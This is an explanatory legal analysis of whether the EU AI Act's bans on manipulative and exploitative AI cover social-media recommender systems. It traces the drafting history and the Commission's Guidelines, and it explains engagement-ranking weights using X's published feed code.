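# The EU AI Act's bans on manipulative and exploitative AI, and whether they cover recommender systems

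## What do the bans say, and how do recommender systems work?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit certain vulnerabilities, in ways likely to cause significant harm. One question is whether these bans cover recommender systems, such as the software that selects and orders the posts and videos in a phone's feed, largely by predicting what will hold the user's attention.

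Lawyers disagree about whether the bans cover recommender systems, meaning any systems that select or order the items a user sees. Regulators who have acted against feeds have so far done so mainly under another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. Whether the AI Act also applies depends on the wording of two short provisions and on what recommender systems do to their users.

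### A law built on tiers of risk

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four tiers. Article 5 bans the top tier, which consists of practices that lawmakers considered an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights. The second tier is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, which companies may sell and use if they meet a set of requirements. The third tier carries only transparency duties. Most AI falls into the fourth tier, where the Act imposes no requirements and companies may sign up to voluntary codes.

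Article 5 originally listed eight banned practices, starting with manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities, followed by others such as social scoring and live facial recognition by the police in public places. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts this as a ninth banned practice, while a law firm's note, Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), counts it as two new prohibitions.

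Only legislation can change Article 5, but the Commission, the EU's executive, must review the article's list of bans every year. The first review was the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most of the Member States that took part in the consultation saw no need for amendments, mainly because it was too early to tell how well the bans were working. The bans had applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them would only start on 2 August 2026, and there were hardly any concrete cases.

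### The wording of the two bans

Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that meets several conditions. The system must use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It must have the objective or effect of materially distorting how a person or group behaves by "appreciably impairing their ability" to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It must also do this in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

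Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban, requires that the system exploit a vulnerability of a person or a specific group due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". In wording much like the manipulation ban's, it also requires that the system have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and that this cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. It has no condition about techniques and omits the manipulation ban's phrase about impairing an informed decision.

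Some of the examples that regulators give are a long way from a feed. Germany's network regulator, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, illustrates the manipulation ban with chatbots that promote self-harm and the exploitation ban with an AI toy that encourages children to take on dangerous challenges. (Anyone who consults that page should know that its list of conditions for the exploitation ban repeats the one about subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. This is a slip, since the Act attaches that condition to the manipulation ban alone.)

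Each ban applies only if all its conditions are met, so it doesn't cover a manipulative system that is harmless or a harmful one that doesn't distort people's behaviour. Distortion can be either the system's "objective" or its "effect", so a company that never set out to distort anybody's behaviour can still meet that condition if its system does so. However, the word "purposefully" in the manipulation ban makes intention harder to disregard than this suggests.

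Among those who must obey it, the Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. When a shop buys a product-recommendation tool from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the shop is the deployer. A social network that builds its own ranking software and runs it on its own users is both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The Act also covers companies based outside the EU if they put the system on the EU market or if people in the EU receive its output. A person scrolling through a feed is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

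### The Commission's Guidelines

The wording of the bans leaves much open to interpretation. The fullest official interpretation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), hereafter the Guidelines. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. They run to well over a hundred pages and go through each ban condition by condition, with examples.

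The European Commission's Guidelines are not binding. The Commission acknowledges in the opening pages that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. It also describes its examples as indicative and says each case must be assessed separately. An example that seems to allow or prohibit a recommender system is therefore good evidence of how the Commission reads the Act and is likely to influence the authorities that enforce it, but a court could still disagree.

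The Guidelines are cited under two dates. The Commission approved the text in February 2025 but, as heise online's *AI Act in practice* explained at the time, postponed formal adoption until all the official language versions were ready. Those versions have been available since 29 July 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, and some catalogues use that date. The Commission undertook to review the Guidelines regularly, but no revision seems to have followed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the Commission's guidance from the middle of 2026, which includes documents on high-risk systems, general-purpose AI and transparency, but none on Article 5.

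Companies have to comply throughout a system's life. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, this calls for continuing monitoring and updates, so that a system that was lawful at launch does not gradually turn into a banned practice. This bears directly on the software behind a feed, which changes all the time, partly because engineers adjust it and partly because it learns from its users.

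### How a feed ranks posts

Most large feeds use some form of engagement ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that a user will watch, click, like, share or reply. Companies tend not to publish the details, but in May 2026 X (formerly Twitter) released documentation for its "For You" feed that describes the whole process of narrowing millions of posts down to the few that appear on the screen (X, 2026).

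The process begins with candidate selection. No platform can examine every post in detail each time somebody opens the app, so the software first gathers a manageable pool. At X, the pool has two main sources. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches everybody else's posts by turning the user's past behaviour into a long list of numbers, turning each post into a list of the same length, and fetching the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

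Next, a neural network uses the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions to predict how likely they are to respond to a candidate post in various ways. X uses a transformer, the type of network that underlies chatbots, and its documentation lists fifteen possible responses. The platform welcomes eleven of them, including liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, following the author and lingering on the post. The other four are unwelcome: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. According to X, its engineers have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that nobody writes rules about what makes a post relevant and the network learns this from people's past behaviour.

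That leaves fifteen probabilities per post, and a feed needs a single order. The software therefore multiplies each probability by a weight, a number the company chooses to express how much it values that action, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sum runs over all the actions, and the post with the highest score goes first.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose video A explains how to mend a bicycle, video B shows two people arguing, and the platform counts only three actions.

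| Action | Weight | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Likes | 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Replies | 2 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Video A scores 1 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.01 = 1.02. Video B scores 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.76, so video A ranks first. The company then decides it wants more conversation and raises the weight on replies from 2 to 10, while the user, the videos and the predictions stay the same. Video A's score rises to 1.10 and video B's to 1.40, so video B now ranks first. The order flips once the weight on replies passes about 5.7.

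The company could reverse the order again by adding "not interested" as a fourth action with a weight of −20. If the predicted chance of that tap is 0.002 for video A (the bicycle) and 0.03 for video B (the row), A's score falls by 0.04 to 1.06 and B's falls by 0.60 to 0.80.

### Real weights

The May release left out the real weights. X added them on 13 August 2026, in a much larger release of code. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article in a Russian security magazine, that under these weights copying a post's link counted forty times as much as liking it.

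Such figures go out of date quickly. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code with the help of an AI model, reported in early December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like now had a weight of 0.708 and a copied link 20, which makes the ratio about 28. A click had a weight of 0.274 and a bookmark had none. The weight for "not interested" had changed four times since August, from −43.2 to −55.72, and a report had a weight of −234. The individual numbers deserve some caution because they are one enthusiast's reading, but platforms certainly do keep changing their weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* made the same observation about the company's earlier release of code, in which the file of weights had already changed once before the analysis came out.

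The system multiplies each weight by the probability that the user will take that action. A report has a weight of −234, but it need not dominate a post's score, because hardly anybody reports anything. On Mick's figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user taps "not interested" takes about 0.056 off the score, roughly what an 8 per cent chance of a like adds.

Outsiders can read the published code and even run parts of it, but they cannot look inside X's servers to confirm that it is the code X uses. Readers raised this concern at once under Slashdot's August story, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Mick ran into a version of this problem. The code now labels posts that fish for replies, and X says predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's score. But the final switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that the change was live.

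### After the score

In a further step, called re-ranking, the software adjusts the scores to take account of the feed as a whole. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that one account doesn't fill the screen, and it adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. If video B in the example were the third in a row from one account, and the platform cut its score by 30 per cent for that reason, it would fall from 1.40 to 0.98 and rank below the bicycle video. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

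The user's response then feeds back into the system in two ways. The faster one is through the user's history. A reply to video B is added to the record the network uses to make its next predictions, so a similar clip may score higher that same evening, even though the network itself has not changed. The slower one is retraining, in which engineers update the network on the recorded behaviour of many users. What the network learns about one person's taste for arguments then affects what it predicts for similar users.

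This creates a feedback loop, because people can only respond to posts they have been shown, and earlier predictions helped determine which posts those were. If the higher weight on replies puts the argument at the top, the platform collects much more data on how people react to arguments than on how they would have reacted to the bicycle post. Platforms can correct for this, for instance by showing some posts at random, but they have to choose to do so.

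### Where the user has a say

Users deliberately choose some of what goes into the ranking. Following an account adds its posts to the pool of candidates. Blocking or muting an account removes its posts, and muting a keyword removes posts that contain it. The software treats these choices as firm instructions and carries them out before it calculates any score.

A tap on "not interested" is weaker. X's published list of filters doesn't include it, and it appears only among the fifteen predicted actions. Although the user has been quite explicit, the system treats the tap as evidence of what they are likely to do next time and weighs it against all the other evidence. Somebody who taps "not interested" on videos of arguments and then watches the next one to the end has given two conflicting signals, and the weights determine which counts for more.

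The process that X documents gives users no way to change the weights, for example to make replies count for less or to stop time spent lingering from counting at all. The network's fifteen predictions estimate what users will do. None of them estimates whether a user will be glad afterwards to have seen the post, and people can regret watching something even if they watched it to the end.

The Knight First Amendment Institute argued that negative feedback of this sort is better than nothing, but that more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better. Such controls are technically possible. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see and change how it ranks their posts.

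## What did lawmakers decide about recommender systems?

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained both bans, but they were so narrow that they could have covered hardly any feeds. Lawmakers widened both over the next three years. During that time, the European Parliament tried to add the feeds of the largest social networks to the list of high-risk systems, but the final Act left them off. The bans neither mention recommender systems nor exempt them, so the drafting history is one of the few clues to what lawmakers intended.

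### A narrow first draft

In the Commission's draft, the manipulation ban covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour. The exploitation ban required the same intent and protected only groups vulnerable because of their age or a physical or mental disability. Both bans required actual or likely physical or psychological harm, so neither would have covered a system that caused only financial loss.

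The Commission's own examples were far from everyday software. In briefings, it described AI finding the most effective frequency for an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers stay on the road longer than is safe, and a talking doll that leads a child into dangerous challenges. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, thought these examples bordered on the fantastical and warned that the bans might have little practical effect.

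Several of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objections apply directly to feeds. They argued that few companies would ever admit to intending to distort anyone's behaviour. They also argued that harm can build up slowly, without any single event serious enough to count, pointing to personalisation and to metrics of engagement and "dwell" (how long a user lingers). They also objected to a recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) under which nobody could presume intent if the distortion came from factors outside the system and beyond the company's control. They took this to exclude harm that arises from how users and the system affect each other, such as discriminatory recommendations on a dating app. The same exclusion would have helped almost any social network, because what a feed shows one person depends on what everybody else posts and clicks.

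They also doubted that the bans added much to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's consumer law against misleading and aggressive practices. The UCPD already prohibited practices that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. The draft also covered decisions unrelated to buying, but its requirement of harm removed much of that extra coverage.

### How the wording changed

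An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Each adopted its own version of the Act before they negotiated the final text.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques (manipulation ban) | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Same as Parliament |
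| Intent (both bans) | Required | Objective or effect | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Source of vulnerability (exploitation ban) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation | Age, physical or mental ability, social or economic situation, personality traits | Same as Council |
| Harm (both bans) | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Significant, of any kind | Significant, of any kind |

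The governments' version of the Act, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), added the words about people's social or economic situation six months before Parliament voted. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, nevertheless attributes those words to Parliament's amendments. The Council's text also replaced the requirement of intent with the phrase "objective to or the effect of". The Member States' ambassadors unanimously sent that text to ministers for approval, so the move away from intent had broad support among governments.

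The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its main change was to extend the manipulation ban from subliminal techniques to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. Without this change, there would be little basis for arguing that the manipulation ban covers recommender systems, because a feed displays its posts openly. The same amendment introduced the awkward word "purposefully". Parliament also extended the manipulation ban to cover distorting a group's behaviour, and the exploitation ban to cover exploiting a single person's vulnerabilities.

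Parliament's amendment replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm." This extended the bans to financial loss but also raised the threshold, since any physical or psychological harm would have been enough under the earlier drafts.

### Which objections the final text met

The final text partly met the objections of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. It no longer requires intent to distort behaviour, although the word "purposefully" leaves some room for argument. Recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time, wording the Council added in 2022. A recital can't create a rule by itself, but it guides interpretation, and this one makes it hard to argue that only sudden harm counts.

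Lawmakers kept the exclusion for outside factors but weakened it, so that it now concerns factors the company could not reasonably foresee and mitigate. This helps a large platform less than the 2021 wording did, because a company that constantly measures how users respond to its feed can foresee many outside factors.

Other critics wanted much more. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) complained that Parliament's version left its central terms undefined. Parliament had added "personality traits" to the list of vulnerabilities without saying what they were. Franklin and his co-authors proposed protecting a person's whole psychological profile, including suggestibility and how easily the person responds to nudges. The negotiators instead removed personality traits from the list. If a recommender system detects and exploits somebody's impulsiveness, the exploitation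 ban applies only if that weakness is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Act still doesn't define "subliminal", "manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques, so the Commission had to explain them in its Guidelines.

Their other main proposal was to ban the distortion of preferences as well as behaviour, and recommender systems were one of their examples. They argued that the feedback loop between a recommender system and its users changes users' tastes over time. This might lead to harmful behaviour much later, when it would be hard to trace back to the system. The final text refers only to behaviour. Someone could still make the argument under the words "objective or effect", but they would have to show how the change in preferences leads to a distorted decision and significant harm.

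*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, made a similar case about recommender systems while the bill was still under discussion. It called for the Act to cover techniques that are not subliminal, and lawmakers accepted this. It also called for "harm to one's time" and "harm to one's autonomy" to count as harms, but neither phrase made it into the bans. Lost time is perhaps the most common complaint about feeds, but the final text does not list it as a harm. A complainant would have to show that hours of unwanted scrolling led to another kind of significant harm, such as damage to mental health.

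### The high-risk listing that Parliament lost

In the same vote of June 2023, Parliament proposed adding certain recommender systems to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The entry covered only systems that recommend user-generated content on social media platforms that count as very large online platforms under the DSA, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The idea predated the plenary vote. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* reported it as a recent addition to the compromise text of 11 May 2023.

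Parliament justified the entry by citing such platforms' influence on online safety, public opinion and elections. The platforms would have had to meet the Act's requirements on data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Providers of a high-risk system have to document what it is designed to optimise for and how much the different parameters matter. For a feed, this would presumably have included the weights on likes, replies and other actions, which most platforms do not disclose.

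Annex III of the final Act has no entry for recommender systems, although Parliament had proposed one. The negotiators kept Parliament's preceding entry under the same heading, which covers AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. The Act gives no reason for omitting recommender systems.

One explanation is that lawmakers left feeds to the DSA. That law already required very large online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks from their recommender systems. Parliament itself had presented the high-risk duties as a complement to the DSA and wanted the DSA's authorities to enforce them, so the other negotiators could easily have replied that the DSA was enough. Recital 118 of the final Act supports this explanation. It places AI systems embedded in very large platforms under the DSA's risk-management framework and presumes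 the corresponding AI Act duties fulfilled unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

But this explains only why feeds have no high-risk duties. It doesn't show that lawmakers also exempted them from Article 5, whose bans apply to any AI system that meets their conditions, whether or not it appears in Annex III. A chatbot that promotes self-harm, one of the German regulator's examples of a banned system, need not be on the high-risk list either. When lawmakers wanted to exclude something from the Act altogether, as with military and national security uses, they did so expressly, and they wrote no such exclusion for platforms. Recital 118 is also a poor basis for an exemption, because it concerns duties that correspond to the DSA's risk management, not prohibitions.

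The better reading is that lawmakers rejected the high-risk duties for recommender systems and left Article 5 unchanged. The DSA may well have been their reason, and it helps explain why regulators have used that law first, but rejecting the high-risk duties for that reason would not exempt recommender systems from Article 5.

The failed amendment also counts against the view that Article 5 bans the recommender systems of large social networks as a class. Parliament proposed conditions for running these systems, which would have made little sense if it had thought they were manipulative by nature. The history is compatible with the narrower view that a particular feed could break the law because of how it works and what it does to people. Today's legal arguments about engagement ranking are mostly about that view.

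### What people asked for in 2024

The Commission held a public consultation in late 2024, before it issued the Guidelines. *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote under contract to the Commission, summarises roughly 380 responses. Industry organisations and companies that provide or deploy AI made up 47 per cent of respondents, civil society groups 14 per cent, academics 11 per cent and citizens just under 6 per cent.

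Respondents mostly asked the Commission to clarify the bans. On the manipulation ban, 204 wanted it to explain the prohibited techniques, 193 the meaning of significant harm, and 185 the meaning of material distortion. Many wanted a clear distinction between manipulation and lawful persuasion, and argued that nudging and targeted marketing should stay legal if they cause no significant harm. On the exploitation ban, some wanted the Commission to recognise temporary vulnerabilities such as emotional distress, and others asked how to assess harm that builds up over time.

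The survey also asked whether people knew of AI systems that met every condition of a ban. About 26 per cent said yes for the manipulation ban and 21 per cent for the exploitation ban. Their examples of manipulation included social media algorithms that exploit cognitive biases and amplify emotionally charged content. For exploitation, they cited recommender systems that promote addictive behaviour, particularly among children and adolescents.

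Yet respondents also mentioned feeds when the survey asked which systems were unclear cases. They asked whether the manipulation ban covered content recommendation on social media, and whether the exploitation ban covered recommender systems that amplify harmful content to vulnerable groups. Some people evidently thought the bans already applied to feeds, while others couldn't tell.

These answers show what worried respondents, but they are weak evidence that any feed meets the legal conditions. Respondents chose to take part, and several of their examples were broad. They cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target voters, under both bans. CEPS doesn't break down the views on feeds by type of respondent, so its analysis doesn't show what the platforms wanted or whether researchers disagreed with them.

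The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2024) asked the Commission to treat behavioural advertising and recommender systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities as prohibited. It did not ask for all recommender systems to be prohibited.

### Article 5 reopened in 2026

Lawmakers amended Article 5 in 2026 but did not settle whether it covers recommender systems. They added the bans on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban on non-consensual material is aimed at "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and it covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person.

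*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions of the new bans. A provider breaks the law if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using the system for the purpose of producing such material. Unlike the older two bans, the new ones do not require proof that the system distorted a person's behaviour or that significant harm followed, which are likely to be the hardest things to prove about a feed.

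Lawmakers do not mention recommender systems in their explanation of these changes. In recitals 10 to 16 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they justify reopening Article 5 by technological and societal developments since 2024, but the only developments they discuss are intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Recitals explain what lawmakers agreed, so a failed proposal about feeds would not normally appear there. The omission shows that no such proposal became law, but it is not evidence that lawmakers considered feeds in 2026 and decided that the existing bans did not cover them.

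## When is an AI system unlawfully manipulative?

In its Guidelines, the European Commission breaks the manipulation ban down into four conditions:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
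4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the behaviour and the behaviour to the harm. FPF treats this link as a fifth condition. Leiser's *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act* (2024), which predates the Guidelines, counts six conditions by treating the impaired ability and the changed decision as separate.

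In *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, García Majado calls the manipulation ban relative or conditional, because the same system can be lawful or unlawful depending on its consequences. By contrast, the Act's ban on scraping the internet for photographs to build facial recognition databases is absolute, since it applies whatever the consequences. A company accused of breaking a conditional ban only has to rebut one of its elements to win.

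The European Commission also says that authorities should interpret all the bans in Article 5 narrowly, because they interfere most with the freedoms of others and carry the Act's highest fines. But several of the Commission's own interpretations of the manipulation ban are rather broad.

The first condition should seldom cause trouble, since it covers providers and deployers alike.

### Three kinds of technique

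A system needs to use only one of the three kinds of technique. In the traditional sense, a subliminal technique relies on a stimulus that people don't consciously perceive, such as an image shown too briefly in a video for viewers to notice. The Guidelines include this example, but they also treat a technique as subliminal if people remain unaware of how it influences them, or of its effect on their decisions or opinions. The Commission's examples include drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another, and altering their sense of time.

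Franklin and colleagues recommended a very similar definition in 2023, borrowing it from earlier research. They preferred it to the traditional one because people can clearly see a stimulus without knowing how it affects them. The definition also partly addresses Leiser's complaint that nobody could say where influence "beyond a person's consciousness" begins. Leiser worried that if the phrase covered only imperceptible stimuli, advertising that exploits people's biometric data might escape the ban.

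The broad definition covers too much. Hardly anybody knows how a supermarket's layout affects what they buy. If that is enough to make a technique subliminal, much of ordinary marketing qualifies, and courts would have to rely almost entirely on the other conditions to separate lawful from unlawful systems. FPF also considers the reference to people's values and opinions highly subjective and hard to apply. A court that followed the Commission's advice to interpret the bans narrowly could well return to the traditional definition.

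The Guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. These techniques typically exploit a cognitive bias, a psychological weakness or a difficult situation. For example, a system might play background sounds or show images that raise users' anxiety so much that it changes their behaviour and seriously harms them.

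Recital 29 of the Act extends the ban on manipulation to cases where people are aware of an attempt to influence them but cannot control or resist it. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a guilt trip, which often works on people who recognise it. A company therefore can't defend itself simply by showing that users knew about the technique.

The Commission interprets "purposefully" as requiring an objective aim, which an authority can infer from a system's design. It doesn't require anyone to have intended harm, and it includes manipulation that a system has learned without any human intending it. It makes an exception where the manipulation is merely incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how the law treats misleading output from generative AI, argues that "purposefully"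 implies "an expectation of absolute proof of manipulative purpose". Requiring such proof would make the ban nearly useless, since companies seldom write such purposes down, but the Commission's interpretation lets authorities rely on a system's design instead.

*Beyond Accuracy* also describes the ban as covering manipulation only if it is intentional, subliminal and harmful. This misreads the Act, which puts "or" between the kinds of technique. The paper's point about "purposefully" is stronger. Lawmakers presumably included the word for a reason, and a court might decide that the Commission's interpretation gives it too little effect.

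Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. The Guidelines give the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative and scam someone. They apply "purposefully" only to manipulative techniques, so a technique can count as deceptive even if it isn't purposeful. The Act's wording, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", could also be read as applying "purposefully" to both.

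The Commission accepts that a chatbot or other generative AI system that incidentally makes things up, without any plan to deceive, may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has told users about this weakness and built in safeguards. This applies only if the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections, where mistakes are likely to have serious consequences. The Act separately requires companies to disclose deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Such disclosure does not always take a deceptive system outside the ban, since the Commission notes that a labelled deepfake can sometimes still distort behaviour.

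The ban seems to cover information that is accurate but misleading, although *Beyond Accuracy* argues that it does not. The Commission's definition includes "false or misleading" information. The Commission also points to consumer law, where the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead people if a trader presents it in a way that distorts their decision. Whether such information is likely to cause significant harm is a separate and usually harder question.

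Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, also complained that Article 5's terms were unclear, and added that the article failed to specify which manipulation techniques it covered. But a closed list would go out of date quickly and would show companies how to get round it. The Guidelines have since supplied definitions and examples.

The definitions overlap, though, which is a weakness. The Commission defines manipulative techniques as those that undermine people's autonomy, and it defines material distortion in much the same way. The two conditions are supposed to be separate, but an authority that proves the distortion will already have proved much of what it needs to show that the technique was manipulative.

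### What counts as distorting behaviour?

Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour. The Commission likewise interprets "appreciably" impairing people's ability to make an informed decision as substantially reducing that ability.

According to the Guidelines, an informed decision requires an understanding of the available options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. Franklin and colleagues had proposed similar requirements, including an understanding of the system's influence. That requirement is demanding, since few people could explain how a chatbot or a shopping site influences them. But the ban applies only if the technique made people substantially less able to decide than they would have been without it, so not every decision has to be fully informed.

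The Commission takes much of its approach to material distortion from the UCPD. Suppose an online shop displays a countdown clock for an offer that never ends. Under the UCPD, an authority only has to show that the clock is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as buying, that they would not otherwise have taken. It doesn't have to find a customer who bought something because of the clock.

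The average consumer is a legal standard that describes a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. Authorities do not have to prove that a certain percentage of consumers were deceived. In *Compass Banca* (2024), which the Guidelines cite, the Court of Justice held that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions, so the standard does not assume perfect rationality.

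For the manipulation ban, the Commission replaces this figure with the average individual in the group that the system targets. This works well enough when a system treats everyone alike, but much less well when it adapts to each user. A message that exploits one person's fear of illness may have no effect on the average person, and a system that sends each user a different message could pass a test based on the average person every time. Authorities may therefore consider the effect on specific individuals where the manipulation is very personalised, or particularly harmful to a vulnerable group. The Act's wording supports this, since the ban refers to the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons".

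The Commission also borrows the UCPD's standard of proof, but its case for this is weaker. It argues that a distorting effect need not have fully materialised if there is enough evidence that it is likely, based on scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's real-life impact. However, the Act uses "reasonably likely" only about harm. It 
refers to the objective or effect of distorting behaviour, "thereby causing" people to take a different decision. A company could argue that lawmakers deliberately left "likely" out of the wording on behaviour.

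The Commission would presumably answer that the Act is meant to complement the UCPD, and that it makes little sense to ban a system for likely harm but require proof that it has already changed somebody's behaviour. That reading seems more sensible, though it is broad.

| | UCPD | Manipulation ban |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Consumers | Any natural person |
| Which decisions | Transactional decisions | Any decision, including outside commerce |
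| Whose perspective | The average consumer | The average member of the targeted group, or sometimes a specific individual |
| Evidence of distortion | A likely effect is enough | A likely effect is enough, according to the Commission |
| Harm | No threshold of significant harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The ban is therefore broader than the UCPD in some ways and narrower in others. If the fake countdown clock only led people to buy a kettle they didn't need, it would probably break consumer law. It would not break the manipulation ban, even if AI decided when to show it, because buying an unneeded kettle does not cause significant harm.

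### Does anybody have to intend it?

Because the Act says "objective, or the effect", intent to distort behaviour is sufficient for the distortion condition but not necessary.

The Guidelines distinguish a manipulative objective from a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use a provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers don't list manipulation as a feature in those documents. If a chatbot flashes imperceptible images to push people into harmful purchases, its design reveals the objective regardless of what those documents say. According to the Commission, the objective can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself.

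Companies sometimes advertise part of their aim. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper about chatbots, quotes the app-store description of Replika, a companion chatbot, which promised users that they could "form an actual emotional connection". The paper treats this as direct evidence of the designers' intention. It is good evidence that they wanted people to become attached to the chatbot, but not that they also wanted to impair anyone's decisions.

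On the Commission's reading, a company that sets out to distort people's behaviour meets this condition even if it fails. But the ban would not apply if the company's efforts were too weak to make significant harm reasonably likely.

### How much harm is significant?

The Guidelines divide harm into physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm. Physical harm includes damage to property as well as injury and death. Psychological harm is harder to measure. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent on it, which can lead to consequences as serious as suicidal behaviour. Harms can also combine, as when an addictive design makes people anxious and the anxiety stops them sleeping.

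The Act doesn't define "significant", so the Commission suggests five factors for assessing it, by analogy with other EU laws. The court judgments it cites for this are about protected nature sites, which shows how little relevant precedent it had. If a chatbot manipulated people into buying worthless investments, the factors would apply roughly as follows.

Severity is how bad the loss is, so losing €30 is less severe than losing one's life savings. Context and cumulative effects include people's existing circumstances and the effects of repeated losses, so losing €500 may be significant for someone who is deep in debt and has already lost €500 twice. Scale and intensity cover how many people the chatbot harms and how strongly. The vulnerability of the people affected matters because a harm that most adults could absorb may be unacceptable for a child or a person with a disability. Duration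 and reversibility also matter, so a loss that the bank refunds within a week is less significant than one that leaves a family without its home. Short-lived harm can still be significant if it happens often.

The Commission's Guidelines don't settle whether many small harms can add up to a significant one. Suppose the chatbot takes €5 from each of a million people. The Commission considers the number of victims relevant, but it also says that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. On that view, the chatbot would not meet the condition, despite making €5 million. A lawyer could reply that the Act refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", which would be strange wording if only individual losses mattered.

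Critics probably object most often to the threshold for harm. FPF calls the overall threshold for both bans high and partly subjective. It considers "significant harm" narrower than the "significant effect" that triggers the rules on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For example, profiling voters to target them with political messages could have a significant effect on them without causing significant harm. Leiser objects that medicine, psychology and law have no common definition of psychological harm, and proposes that courts apply the ban to techniques that are likely to cause, or could cause, physical or psychological harm of any degree. That would help victims, but the Act requires the harm to be "significant", and a court can't simply ignore that word.

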